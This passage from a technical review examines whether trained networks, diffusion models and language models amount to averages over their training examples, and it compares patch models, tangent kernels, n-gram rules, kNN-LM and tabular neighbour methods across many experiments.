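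However, the original test did take the patch sizes, and only those, from the trained networks. The best size shrinks as the noise falls, and Kamb and Ganguli had no way to calculate it beforehand, so they chose the size for each step by comparing candidates with the network's own estimates. This gives the formula only a few adjustable numbers, far too few to encode the images it predicted. For the network with attention, they reused the sizes from a different network, so its lower score of 0.77 comes from a purer prediction.

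### Disagreements about locality

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) conclude that locality comes from the images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, rather than from the network's convolutions. They show that the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies on nearby pixels in much the same way as a deep network. On specialised data sets, the pixels a denoiser relies on can form quite different patterns. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this by analysing a masking strategy that changes which pixels are used by weakening the correlations between them during training.

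If Lukoianov and colleagues are right, one can work out suitable patches from the training images before training any network, which would remove the main weakness of the original test. They built a denoiser that uses patches chosen this way and report that it matches a deep network's estimates better than earlier formulas do.

Niedoba and colleagues put the competing formulas through a common test. They compared images from 1,000 starting points with those of NCSN++, a more elaborate network than the small convolutional ones. These are the $r^2$ values:

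| Method | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image average | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Patches at the same position (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Patches from pixel correlations (Lukoianov and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Best patch model (Niedoba and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

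Kamb and Ganguli's version with translation symmetry scored 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The best patch model replaces the hard edges of patches with graded weights, which Niedoba and colleagues fitted to the outputs of a trained network. They also added images generated by that network to the training images. The model therefore partly describes that network, and it still falls well short of a second trained network.

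The linear denoiser uses only the average of the training images and the correlations between their pixels, yet it scores nearly as well as the best patch model, and slightly better on animal faces. Like ridge regression, it can be written as a weighted sum of training images, but the weights can be negative and no image has to resemble the noisy one. A decent $r^2$ on its own is therefore weak evidence that a network works by matching patches. The patch model has a clearer lead in average squared error on CIFAR-10, where its error is about a third lower than the linear denoiser's.

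Patch averaging also takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, the version with translation symmetry may have to compare each patch with about 51 million others at every step. Niedoba and colleagues list low efficiency among the limitations of all these methods, so even a perfect formula would not replace the network in practice.

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, explain why the patches need to shrink. Singling out one image among 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits of information. If a noisy patch carries more than that, the training image it came from gets all the weight and the model copies that image, but if it carries less, several images share the weight and the model can produce something new. Patches carry more information as the noise falls,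 so they have to get smaller. In experiments on several data sets, the switch from new images to copies happened about where the theory predicts.

They also tested patch averages on U-Nets with attention and on diffusion transformers, whose designs don't enforce locality. Early in training, the median $r^2$ was between about 0.85 and 0.93. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined, so the patch average describes these networks better early in training than at the end. Kamb and Ganguli had already found that, from the same noise, a finished network with attention often produced a recognisable object where the patch average produced only a mosaic of plausible fragments.

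## Experiments comparing neural networks with averaging methods

Researchers have tested the averaging view of ordinary networks much as they tested the patch formulas for image generators. Some compared a network's outputs with those of a kernel machine or a look-up rule. Others measured how much accuracy a network loses when its kernel is held fixed, and still others built networks designed to predict from neighbours.

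### Kernels taken from a trained network

Bell and colleagues tested their exact path kernel on a small network with one hidden layer, trained to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. On 100 test points, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Their theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that they calculated the kernel correctly. Their test on handwritten digits was more informative about Domingos's older approximation, which uses a single query gradient per training step. Its predictions differed clearly from the network's, and a close match required 200 gradients per step.

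The similarity scores for the three clusters did not follow distance from the query. Some examples near the boundaries between clusters counted for more than the rest of their class. The kernel machine was exact, but it did not predict from nearby examples.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tried a kernel that takes less computation. They used the tangent kernel of the finished network only, not those from earlier in training, summed it over the classes and rescaled it so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. They then fitted a kernel machine to the same labels the network learned from, as a surrogate for the network. No theorem guarantees that the surrogate agrees with the network, so the two could have disagreed.

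They compared the probabilities that the network and the surrogate gave to the correct class, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 over eight combinations of network and data set, so the two models agreed on the order of about 85% to 94% of pairs. The table compares several kernels on an image classifier (ResNet18) and a language network that judges whether sentences are grammatical (BERT). Accuracy is shown as the difference from the network's accuracy, in percentage points.

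| Kernel | ResNet18: rank correlation | ResNet18: accuracy | BERT: rank correlation | BERT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, summed over classes | 0.78 | −0.3 | 0.81 | +0.1 |
| The same, with compressed gradients | 0.74 | −0.2 | 0.80 | +0.1 |
| Gradients added over classes first, then compressed | 0.41 | −0.3 | 0.72 | +0.5 |
| Last-layer features | 0.63 | −0.2 | 0.52 | −0.1 |

All four kernels do equally well on accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which is the best copy. The third surrogate is right about as often as ResNet18 but is confident about quite different images. Any two good classifiers will also agree to some extent, however they work, so a useful baseline would be the correlation between two networks trained from different starting points, similar to the second trained network used in the tests of image generators.

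Engel and colleagues never saw a small group of training examples dominate a prediction. The highest-scoring images contributed little compared with the bulk of the training set, and the researchers warn that showing only those images could mislead people. The surrogate's sum therefore fails the locality condition in practice.

Engel and colleagues also tested how well the same kernel finds relevant training examples. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabelled those images as one target class. They flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. The tangent kernel flagged every tampered image with almost no false alarms, although its surrogate's rank correlation with this network was only 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on tampered ones. With last-layer features, fewer than 2% of the flagged images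 had the square. A kernel can therefore be good at retrieving the examples responsible for a behaviour without closely reproducing the network.

### Look-up rules for language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text. An N-gram model does this by finding every place in the training text where the same last few tokens occur, and counting which tokens came next. N is the number of tokens in each sequence it counts. This is a true neighbour method, in which the neighbours are the matching places, their labels are the tokens that followed, and each match gets equal weight.

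The infini-gram version, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines formally, uses the longest match available:

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(c\,w)}{\mathrm{count}(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training text, and $w$ is a possible next token. If $c$ is "loved to", and "play" follows 6 of its 10 occurrences, the rule gives "play" a probability of 60%.

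*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared such rules with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. Each rule covers up to seven tokens and keeps each one, ignores it or treats it as a wildcard, which gives 378 rules. The table shows how often a rule and the transformer had the same most probable next token, on text that was not used to build either.

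| Rule | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match, up to 7 tokens | 57% | 44% |
| Best-fitting match length, chosen for each token | 66% | 53% |
| Best-fitting of all 378 rules, chosen for each token | 78% | 65% |

(Choosing rules by a different distance measure raises the last row to 79% and 68%, the figures in Nguyen's abstract.)

Only the first row is a prediction. For the other two, Nguyen picked the rule closest to the transformer's output after seeing that output. Choosing among match lengths this way adds 9 points on both data sets, although the rules are no richer than before. With enough rules to choose from, the agreement would be uninformative, much like the trivial recipe for example weights. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every possible token would always score 100%.

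Nguyen's rules are not that empty, because he also compared whole probability distributions. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the average distance on the stories was 0.27 for the best of all the rules and 0.47 for the longest match. Still, he calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't indicate beforehand which rule will fit.

Longer look-ups do not close the gap. On Wikipedia, the longest-match rule's agreement stays at about 44% whether it uses up to four tokens or up to seven, because long sequences rarely recur exactly. Nguyen also found that transformers' predictions first approach those of the short rules during training and later move away from them, while continuing to approach those of the longer rules. The patch averages for image generators likewise fitted best early in training.

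Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, compared many ways of predicting children's stories from a window of up to 32 tokens. Counting models, including infini-gram, did worse than deep transformers with the same window, so the transformers' advantage doesn't come only from reading more text at once. They also built a model that combines tokens in a tree and performs about as well as transformers for windows of about eight tokens, but that model is a trained network with learned features, not a look-up table.

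### Freezing the kernel

If the tangent kernel never changed, one could compute it before training and use it instead of training the network. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how this would affect error. They trained an image classifier normally for a while, then froze its tangent kernel and continued training with the kernel fixed. Freezing after three or four passes through the data gave at most a third of the error that resulted from freezing at the start. Freezing after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as 200 passes of ordinary training.

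A fixed kernel can therefore perform as well as a network, but only after the network has learned the kernel, so the network must still be trained.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) studied how the error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. In many experiments the error is roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means that it falls faster. They used small pictures of dogs and horses, and scaled the network so that it approaches a fixed kernel as its width grows. The last column follows from $\beta$.

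| Method | $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own kernel, frozen at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width from 64 to 16 or 1,024 channels, or moderately changed its learning rate. With a fixed number of examples, making the network very wide eventually hurt its performance, and its error moved towards that of the infinitely wide kernel. The theorem about wide networks is correct, but the networks it describes did not perform best in these experiments.

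They also trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, then used each network's final kernel to fit only 500 images. The error kept falling as the number of images used to train the network grew. The final prediction is a sum over 500 examples, but much of its accuracy came from training images outside that sum, so anyone who read the 500 contributions as a full account of the prediction would miss the influence of those images.

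Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changes quickly for the first two or three passes through the training data and then more slowly. Vyas and colleagues later found that it improves steadily through most of training, and they dispute that it settles early. The two groups used different networks and data, but both found that the starting kernel is a poor substitute for the final one.

Fixed kernels do better than neural networks when data are scarce, because a network then has few examples from which to learn a better measure of similarity. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (Kim, Lozano and Yang, 2020) cites work in which the kernel of an infinitely wide network beat both the corresponding network and random forests when trained on only a few examples.

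### A gap one can prove

The experiments do not show whether a better fixed kernel could match the neural networks, but for some problems no fixed kernel can. In one such problem, each input is a list of $d$ entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of two of the entries. The learner is not told which two. This is a parity problem, because the label depends on whether the number of −1s among the two entries is even or odd.

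If a method has label-free weights, the $n$ training inputs determine those weights as functions of the query, $w_1(x),\dots,w_n(x)$. The method's predictions are then always a linear combination of these $n$ functions, whatever the labels are.

There are $N=d(d-1)/2$ possible pairs, and each gives a different target function. Multiply the functions for two different pairs and average over all inputs, and the result is zero. The $N$ targets therefore behave like $N$ perpendicular arrows of length 1. Combinations of $n$ functions form a space of at most $n$ dimensions, and the squared lengths of the arrows' shadows in that space add up to at most $n$. The part of each arrow outside the space is error that the method can't avoid, so, averaged over the possible pairs,

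$$\text{squared error}\;\ge\;1-\frac nN$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 1,000 entries there are 499,500 pairs, and reducing the average error to 0.05 takes at least 474,525 examples. The bound applies to kNN with a fixed k, kernel smoothers, kernel ridge regression with any fixed kernel, and (apart from a negligible correction for the initial output) infinitely wide networks with a fixed tangent kernel. A kernel designed for the right pair would do far better, but you would have to know the pair already to design it.

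A network can find the pair because it can change its features. Consider a hidden unit that computes $(w\cdot x)^2/2$, with starting weights of +1 or −1, and suppose the label is $x_1x_2$. While the network's output is still small, each residual is almost equal to the label, and gradient descent moves weight $w_i$ in proportion to the average of $x_1x_2\,x_i\,(w\cdot x)$. With unlimited data, this average is

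- $w_2$ for the first weight,
- $w_1$ for the second weight,
- 0 for every other weight.

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ start with the same sign, each makes the other grow while the other weights don't change. Eventually the unit computes a multiple of $(x_1+x_2)^2/2$, which equals $1+x_1x_2$. Subtracting a constant gives the right answer.

With $n$ examples, each average has a random error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, against a signal of size 1. For 1,000 entries, 100,000 examples reduce the random error to 0.1, which is enough to pick out the two weights. For 10,000 entries, a million examples do the same, while a fixed kernel needs at least 47 million to reach an error of 0.05. This calculation covers only the early part of training and uses a convenient activation function. In 2023 Margalit Glasgow proved the corresponding result for a two-layer ReLU network trained on small batches. The number of examples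 this network needs grows in proportion to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the fixed-kernel bound grows with $d^2$.

The gap widens when more entries are hidden. With 100 entries and a product of three, there are 161,700 possible triples, and a fixed kernel needs over 150,000 examples to get the error down to 0.05. Checking every triple against 30 labelled examples almost always identifies the right one, but a method with label-free weights can't use the labels to decide which inputs count as similar.

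### Teaching kernels to learn features

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a fixed tangent kernel can't learn features from the data. In the parity example, the hidden units' initial tangent kernel is proportional to $(x\cdot x')^2$, which weights every pair of input entries equally.

This is an objection to fixed kernels, not to kernels in general. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and other co-authors introduced a kernel method that learns features in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Their recursive feature machine uses a matrix $M$ to decide how much each direction of the input matters, for example in the kernel $(x^\top M x')^2$. It starts with all directions equal and repeats two steps:

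1. Fit a kernel machine $f$ with the current $M$.
2. Work out how $f$ changes when each training input changes slightly, and set

$$M=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The gradients are with respect to the input, not the parameters. Directions that strongly affect the prediction get more weight in the next round. If $f$ has learned $x_1x_2$, its gradient is $(x_2,x_1,0,\dots,0)$, and on average $M$ has ones on the diagonal for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and zeros elsewhere. The kernel becomes $(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')^2=2+2\,x_1x_2\,x_1'x_2'$, which does not depend on the other entries.

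The first fit will usually be much worse than that, but *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that it can still be good enough. When the target depends on only a few directions of the input, the first fit mainly captures the simplest part of the target, yet its gradients can already be used to identify those directions.

Radhakrishnan and his co-authors derived the second step from neural networks. In a trained network, the same average of gradients correlates closely with the pattern in the network's weights, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes. This suggests that networks and recursive feature machines pick out similar directions, but their predictions can still differ. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to narrow a remaining gap to neural networks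 on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the method to find directions in a language model's internal activity that represent particular concepts.

For any given feature matrix $M$, the kernel ridge formula gives the exact weight of each training example in a recursive feature machine's prediction. But $M$ depends on the labels, which is why the parity bound does not apply to the method. The weights therefore depend on the labels too, so they are valid only in the same limited sense as a random forest's.

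### Networks built to use neighbours

A network can also be designed from the start so that it has to predict from training examples. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, NN-kNN. It turns an image or text into features, measures its distance to stored examples and activates those within a learned radius. Each active example votes for its own class with a learned strength. Training adjusts the features, radii and strengths together. The table gives NN-kNN's accuracy on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN).

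| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN, 500 stored examples per query | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN, 2,000 stored examples per query | 67.5% | 84.1% |
| kNN on the ordinary network's features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| kNN on the original images | 33.9% | 46.9% |

NN-kNN was almost as accurate as the neural network it was compared with, but that network is small. For comparison, the ResNet18 that Engel and colleagues used classifies 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ye, Leake and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the test images levelled off, so the accuracies of all the trained models are somewhat higher than they would be on new images. The last two rows show how much accuracy depends on the features. Replacing pixels with a network's features nearly doubles the accuracy of plain kNN, and on house numbers plain kNN then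 does as well as NN-kNN.

Neighbour methods have had more success with tables, such as lists of patients or house sales. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, updated a method from 2004 and called the result ModernNCA. Its prediction is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i \exp(-\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2)\,y_i}{\sum_j\exp(-\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_j)\|^2)}$$

where a network computes the features $\varphi$. This is a Gaussian kernel smoother in a learned space. During training, the model predicts each example from the others and adjusts $\varphi$ to reduce the error. The predictions are true averages, though the weights depend on the labels through $\varphi$.

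On 300 data sets, ModernNCA ranked first for classification and just behind CatBoost, a leading form of boosted trees, for regression. It also beat the other neural networks in the comparison. This is strong evidence that a model that predicts by averaging need not be less accurate on tabular data, provided it can learn its own similarity measure.

An earlier model, TabR, also retrieves neighbours in a learned space. It adds a correction to each neighbour's label based on how the neighbour differs from the query, then combines the result with the query's own features and passes everything through another network. Its output is therefore not an average of the neighbours' labels.

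Newer models have since overtaken both boosted trees and ModernNCA. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists ModernNCA and xRFM, a recursive feature machine for tables, among the competitors on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, tabular foundation models and systems that automatically tune and combine many models held all of the top ten places. TabPFN-3.5, which ranked first, is pretrained on artificial tables and then takes a new training table as context, somewhat as a language model uses examples in a prompt. It still uses the training rows at prediction time, but processes them through several layers of attention, so its predictions are not simple averages of the training labels.

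### Memory, time and equivalence

ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, which take up about 45 megabytes. Each gradient is the same size, and a tangent kernel summed over ten classes needs ten gradients per training image, or about 22 terabytes for 50,000 images. Engel and colleagues avoided storing all of this at once, but computing the kernel on a single high-end graphics processor still took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers cut these times to about an hour for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT, with only slightly lower agreement.

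Kernel regression also needs the similarity of every pair of training examples. *DANCE* (2026) describes it as generally fast for fewer than 70,000 examples. For 70,000 examples, the matrix of similarities has 4.9 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes. For a million, it would take up 4 terabytes. Look-up tables for text are also large. In *The COUNT* (2026), a table covering contexts of up to six tokens takes up 797 gigabytes, even though it leaves out rare contexts and keeps at most 32 continuations per context.

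Models designed to use their training data when making predictions need less computation. NN-kNN compares each query with only 500 examples. TabPFN-3.5 can process up to a million training rows once, save the results, and then score a new row in well under a second.

The next table applies the test of practical equivalence to the methods that are supposed to reproduce an existing network.

| Averaging version | Agreement with the network | Available without training the network? | Main cost |
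|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path kernel | Exact, under its conditions | No | All training states, and gradients for every example at each |
| Tangent kernel of the finished network | Rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.88 | No | Hours to weeks of computing, or less with compression |
| Longest-match look-up | 44% to 57% of top choices | Yes | Very large tables |
| Tangent kernel frozen at the start | Exact only for infinite width; otherwise usually less accurate | Yes | Similarities between all pairs of examples |

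The exact path kernel is formally equivalent to the network, but nobody could use it in the network's place. The finished network's tangent kernel is an approximation that helps researchers study the network but still depends on it. The look-up rules and the frozen kernel don't require training the network, but for networks of ordinary size their predictions are noticeably different from the trained network's, or worse.

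ModernNCA comes closest to practical success, but as an alternative to other models. On many tabular datasets, it can do the same job as boosted trees or an ordinary neural network with a reasonable amount of computation, and it calculates its predictions directly from its averaging weights. It does not reproduce any particular network's predictions, so its success does not show that existing networks are averaging models.

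## Whether an averaging form confines a model to its training data

People often argue from the averaging formulas that if a prediction is a sum over training examples, the model can only interpolate between known cases and can't extrapolate beyond them. Morel, for example, calls a network's prediction a "trajectory-dependent interpolation of the training data".

### Where the inference breaks down

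The inference is correct for some methods. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) studies a kernel smoother over the k nearest neighbours that passes exactly through every training label. One version gives the i-th neighbour a weight proportional to $\ln(r_{k+1}/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is its distance from the query. With k = 2 on the three-point data, it predicts 1.73 for a query at 3, 1.68 at 10 and 1.67 at 1,000. The curve flattens out beyond the data, and Mitra concludes that the method "cannot extrapolate". He suspects that deep networks have the same weakness, and mentions the AI systems that malfunctioned when the Covid pandemic suddenly changed their input data.

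Two properties confine Mitra's smoother to its training data. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one, so its predictions stay within the range of the labels. It also uses a fixed measure of distance, so a query far outside the data gets an answer close to the one at the edge. Most models with an averaging form lack at least one of these properties.

Negative weights remove the limit on the range, as the least-squares line has already shown. Mitra notes in passing that Lagrange interpolation, which draws a polynomial through the data, has the same formula as his smoother except that its weights can be negative. For the query 3, it gives the inputs 0, 1 and 2 the weights 1, −3 and 3. If the labels are 0, 1 and 4, the squares of the inputs, it predicts −3 + 12 = 9. For the query 10 the weights are 36, −80 and 45, and the prediction is 100. Both answers continue the pattern correctly, although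 each is a weighted sum of three training labels. (Weights this large also magnify errors. Raising the last label by 0.1 would raise the prediction at 10 by 4.5.)

A learned similarity can remove the other limit even if every weight is non-negative. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 0 to 9, labelled 1 if odd and 0 if even, and the model has learned to compare numbers by their remainder after division by 2. The nearest neighbours of 1,000,001 are then 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their labels average to 1, which is correct. The prediction is an average of training labels, even though 1,000,001 is numerically far from every training input.

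For a language model, the limit on the range excludes almost nothing. Each label is the token that came next, which we can write as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. Averages of such lists include every probability distribution over the tokens in the training text. A model that only averages these lists can therefore write sentences that occur nowhere in that text.

The path-kernel formula does imply one limit. Take the model $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and suppose $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. For the query (0, 1), the tangent kernel with each training example is zero, so training leaves the prediction at the random initial value of $w_2$. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that the error remaining after training converges lies close to the patterns that the final kernel cannot capture.

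This limit depends on the kernel the network has learned, so one has to measure how much it matters in practice. In one of Morel's examples, a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 gave them clearly separated gradients, but the gradients of the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not form separate clusters. In another, a network trained on handwritten digits correctly identified 77 of 100 printed ones. The change of style caused many errors, but the network still did much better than guessing, which would have got about 10 right.

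### Outlines and sequences

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Adrien Courtois, Jean-Michel Morel and Pablo Arias tested the inference on tasks with a simple exact solution, to see whether training would find it.

In their main experiment, Courtois and his co-authors trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, to fill in the outlines of irregular shapes. One can do this by moving along each row of pixels and counting crossings of the outline, since an odd count means one is inside. (The rule needs some refinement where the outline runs along the row.) The training set contained 10,000 computer-generated shapes. The overlap between the network's shape and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the area that either covers, reached 99.80%. The network also perfectly filled several tricky shapes from outside the training set, but on a much more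 complex shape the overlap dropped to 51%. They conclude that the network had not learned the exact rule, which would have worked for that shape too.

Results were better on a simpler task. Each input is a row of 64 positions with exactly two peaks, and the task is to determine whether position 32 lies between them. There are only 2,016 possible inputs, and a small network trained on 1,024 of them classified all 2,016 correctly.

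Copying the answers of similar inputs would not have worked here. The answer is no for peaks at 10 and 20 but yes for peaks at 10 and 40. In both cases, the answer is yes for about half of all inputs that share one peak with the query, so a vote among them would be close to chance. But the training set covers half of all possible inputs, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolation.

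With more than two peaks, networks trained by plain gradient descent became less accurate outside the training set. Switching to Adam fixed this. The theorem did not cover Adam at the time, but Guo and colleagues have since extended it to Adam, so an averaging formula now exists for both training methods.

The last task was the strongest test of extrapolation. The input is a row of 128 positions, and for each position the network must report whether the number of peaks so far is odd. Courtois and his co-authors designed a network that can do this exactly. It relies on the fact that, if $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1,

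$$\max(0,u-v)+\max(0,v-u)$$

equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. Seven rounds of such comparisons, first between neighbouring positions and then between the results, are enough for 128 positions. The researchers then trained networks of this design to see whether gradient descent would find the solution. For the results below they used sequences with 10 peaks, of which more than $10^{14}$ exist, and a training set of 10,000.

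| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed structure, width 8 or more | Error of $10^{-7}$ on 100,000 sequences with 20 peaks |
| Same structure, width below 8 | Did not find the solution unless training started very close to it |
| One convolution enlarged | Did not find the solution at any width |
| Extra convolutions added | Error of about $10^{-4}$ with 4 peaks, $10^{-3}$ with 10 and $10^{-2}$ with 20 |

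Courtois and his co-authors conclude from this mixed record that neural networks are little more than sophisticated kernel machines that interpolate between known data. The abstract of the version published in 2023 goes further, stating that they found no ability to extrapolate on complex tasks, even where the network's structure would allow it.

The experiments don't support such a general conclusion. The training set contained no sequence with 20 peaks, yet one network handled them almost perfectly. If the averaging form made extrapolation impossible, there could be no exceptions. The theorem also gives no reason why a width of 8 should work and a width of 7 should fail. (Strictly, the kink in the ReLU function puts all the networks of this design outside the smooth version of the theorem, but that applies to the successes and the failures alike.)

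The network with extra convolutions also made fewer errors with 4 peaks, which it had never trained on, than with 10 peaks, which it had trained on. A model that depended only on closeness to its training data should have made more errors with 4. A simpler explanation is that more peaks make the task harder.

The evidence of failure is also limited. The 51% figure comes from a single picture, and the researchers did not measure how quickly the overlap falls as shapes become more complex. The experiments do show that gradient descent often misses an exact rule that the network could represent, and that small changes to the network or the training method can determine whether it finds the rule.

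### Language models with a nearest-neighbour store

Some language models use literal averages over stored text for part of their predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained transformer and ran it over a large text. For every position they stored the transformer's internal vector for the preceding text, together with the token that came next. To predict the next token $w$ in a new text $c$, their model, called kNN-LM, finds the k most similar stored vectors and computes

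$$p(w\mid c)=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(c)}e^{-d_i}\,\mathbf 1[w_i=w]}{\sum_{i\in N_k(c)}e^{-d_i}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid c)$$

Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to stored vector $i$, $w_i$ is the token that followed it, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the transformer's own prediction. The fraction is a kernel smoother with a learned similarity. In the main test, the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.25, so the average had a weight of one quarter in the final prediction.

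On Wikipedia text, a store built from the transformer's own training data lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. An N-gram model used in place of the store lowered perplexity by only about 0.2 points, so most of the benefit depended on the learned similarity.

A store can also include text that the transformer never trained on. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a store of about 3 billion tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion.

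Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether lower perplexity makes a model better at other tasks. They added stores to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of general text and the other 200 million from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the store matched the test text and rose when it didn't. Accuracy often improved slightly on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. But some of these gains depended little on relevant memories, since the mathematics textbooks also helped with reviews.

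On reasoning tasks, the stores mostly had no effect or slightly lowered performance. Geng and colleagues describe the harm as significant, but many of the differences are below one percentage point. On school mathematics problems, the general store lowered Llama-2's score from 14.8% to 12.1% and Llama-3's from 45.7% to 44.3%, while the score of the third model, Mistral, barely changed.

They also ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. On questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages, this raised the score from 25 to only 50 out of 100. Having the right example in the sum is not enough if other examples get more weight.

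One of their test questions lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks how many instruments there are. The model without a store correctly answered 11. The store returned passages that also ended just before a number, such as the completion time of a delivery route, and the model with the store answered 10. The similarity measure had found places where a number came next, but not places where that number was 11. For averaging to work here, the features would have to put texts with the answer 11 close together, so the network would have to count the instruments before averaging.

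These results come from models that are small by today's standards, and Geng and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger ones. They think larger stores are unlikely to improve reasoning, though they don't rule it out.

Khandelwal and colleagues thought a store would be especially useful for rare patterns such as names and facts. However, *kNNProxy* (2026) cites evidence that the gains are mostly on common tokens, and that rare tokens benefit little even if the store contains many of them.

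Another problem is the size of the store, which *MLP Memory* (2025) puts at nearly 500 gigabytes for about 100 million tokens, even with the small GPT-2 model. The paper suggests training a neural network to imitate the nearest-neighbour search, which reverses the usual proposal to replace a network with such a search.

### Training on a model's own attempts

The sum described so far covers a fixed collection of examples. Many language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

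Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, shows that each update still has the form of a kernel-weighted sum. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is one token long, and let $z(x)$ be the list of scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A small training step changes these scores by approximately

$$\Delta z(x)\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{y_i\sim\pi_t(x_i)}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,(e_{y_i}-\pi_t(x_i))\big]$$

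where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of prompts and $K_t$ is the tangent kernel. The model's current probabilities are $\pi_t(x_i)$, its sampled answer is $y_i$, and $e_{y_i}$ is a list with a 1 for that answer and 0 elsewhere. The reward $r$ includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Here the model produces the answers $y_i$, which people supply in ordinary training. If it makes several attempts to multiply 17 by 24, and a checking program rewards the one that reaches 408, that attempt becomes a training example even if nobody ever wrote those steps down. The updated model then makes the next attempts. People still choose the problems and the scoring, but even a model confined to these examples can go beyond what people have written.

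In some forms of reinforcement learning, the labels come partly from the model too. Temporal-difference learning trains a model to predict future reward, and its target is the reward just received plus the model's own estimate of the reward still to come. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) extend the theory of very wide networks to this case. They derive a closed formula for the predictions as both the data and the targets change, and test it on a simple grid world.

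It is less clear how far a model can get from its starting point in this way. Tomihari cites 2025 studies that found reinforcement learning mostly reweights solutions the model could already produce, and he offers a partial explanation. In the two models he examined, each with about 3 billion parameters, the feature vectors of different texts pointed in similar directions. One part of the update therefore raises the probability of a rewarded token in almost any context, which makes the model more confident and its answers less varied.

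A single step can only reinforce attempts the model has just made. This restricts the model less over many steps, because rare attempts can become common and later attempts can build on them.

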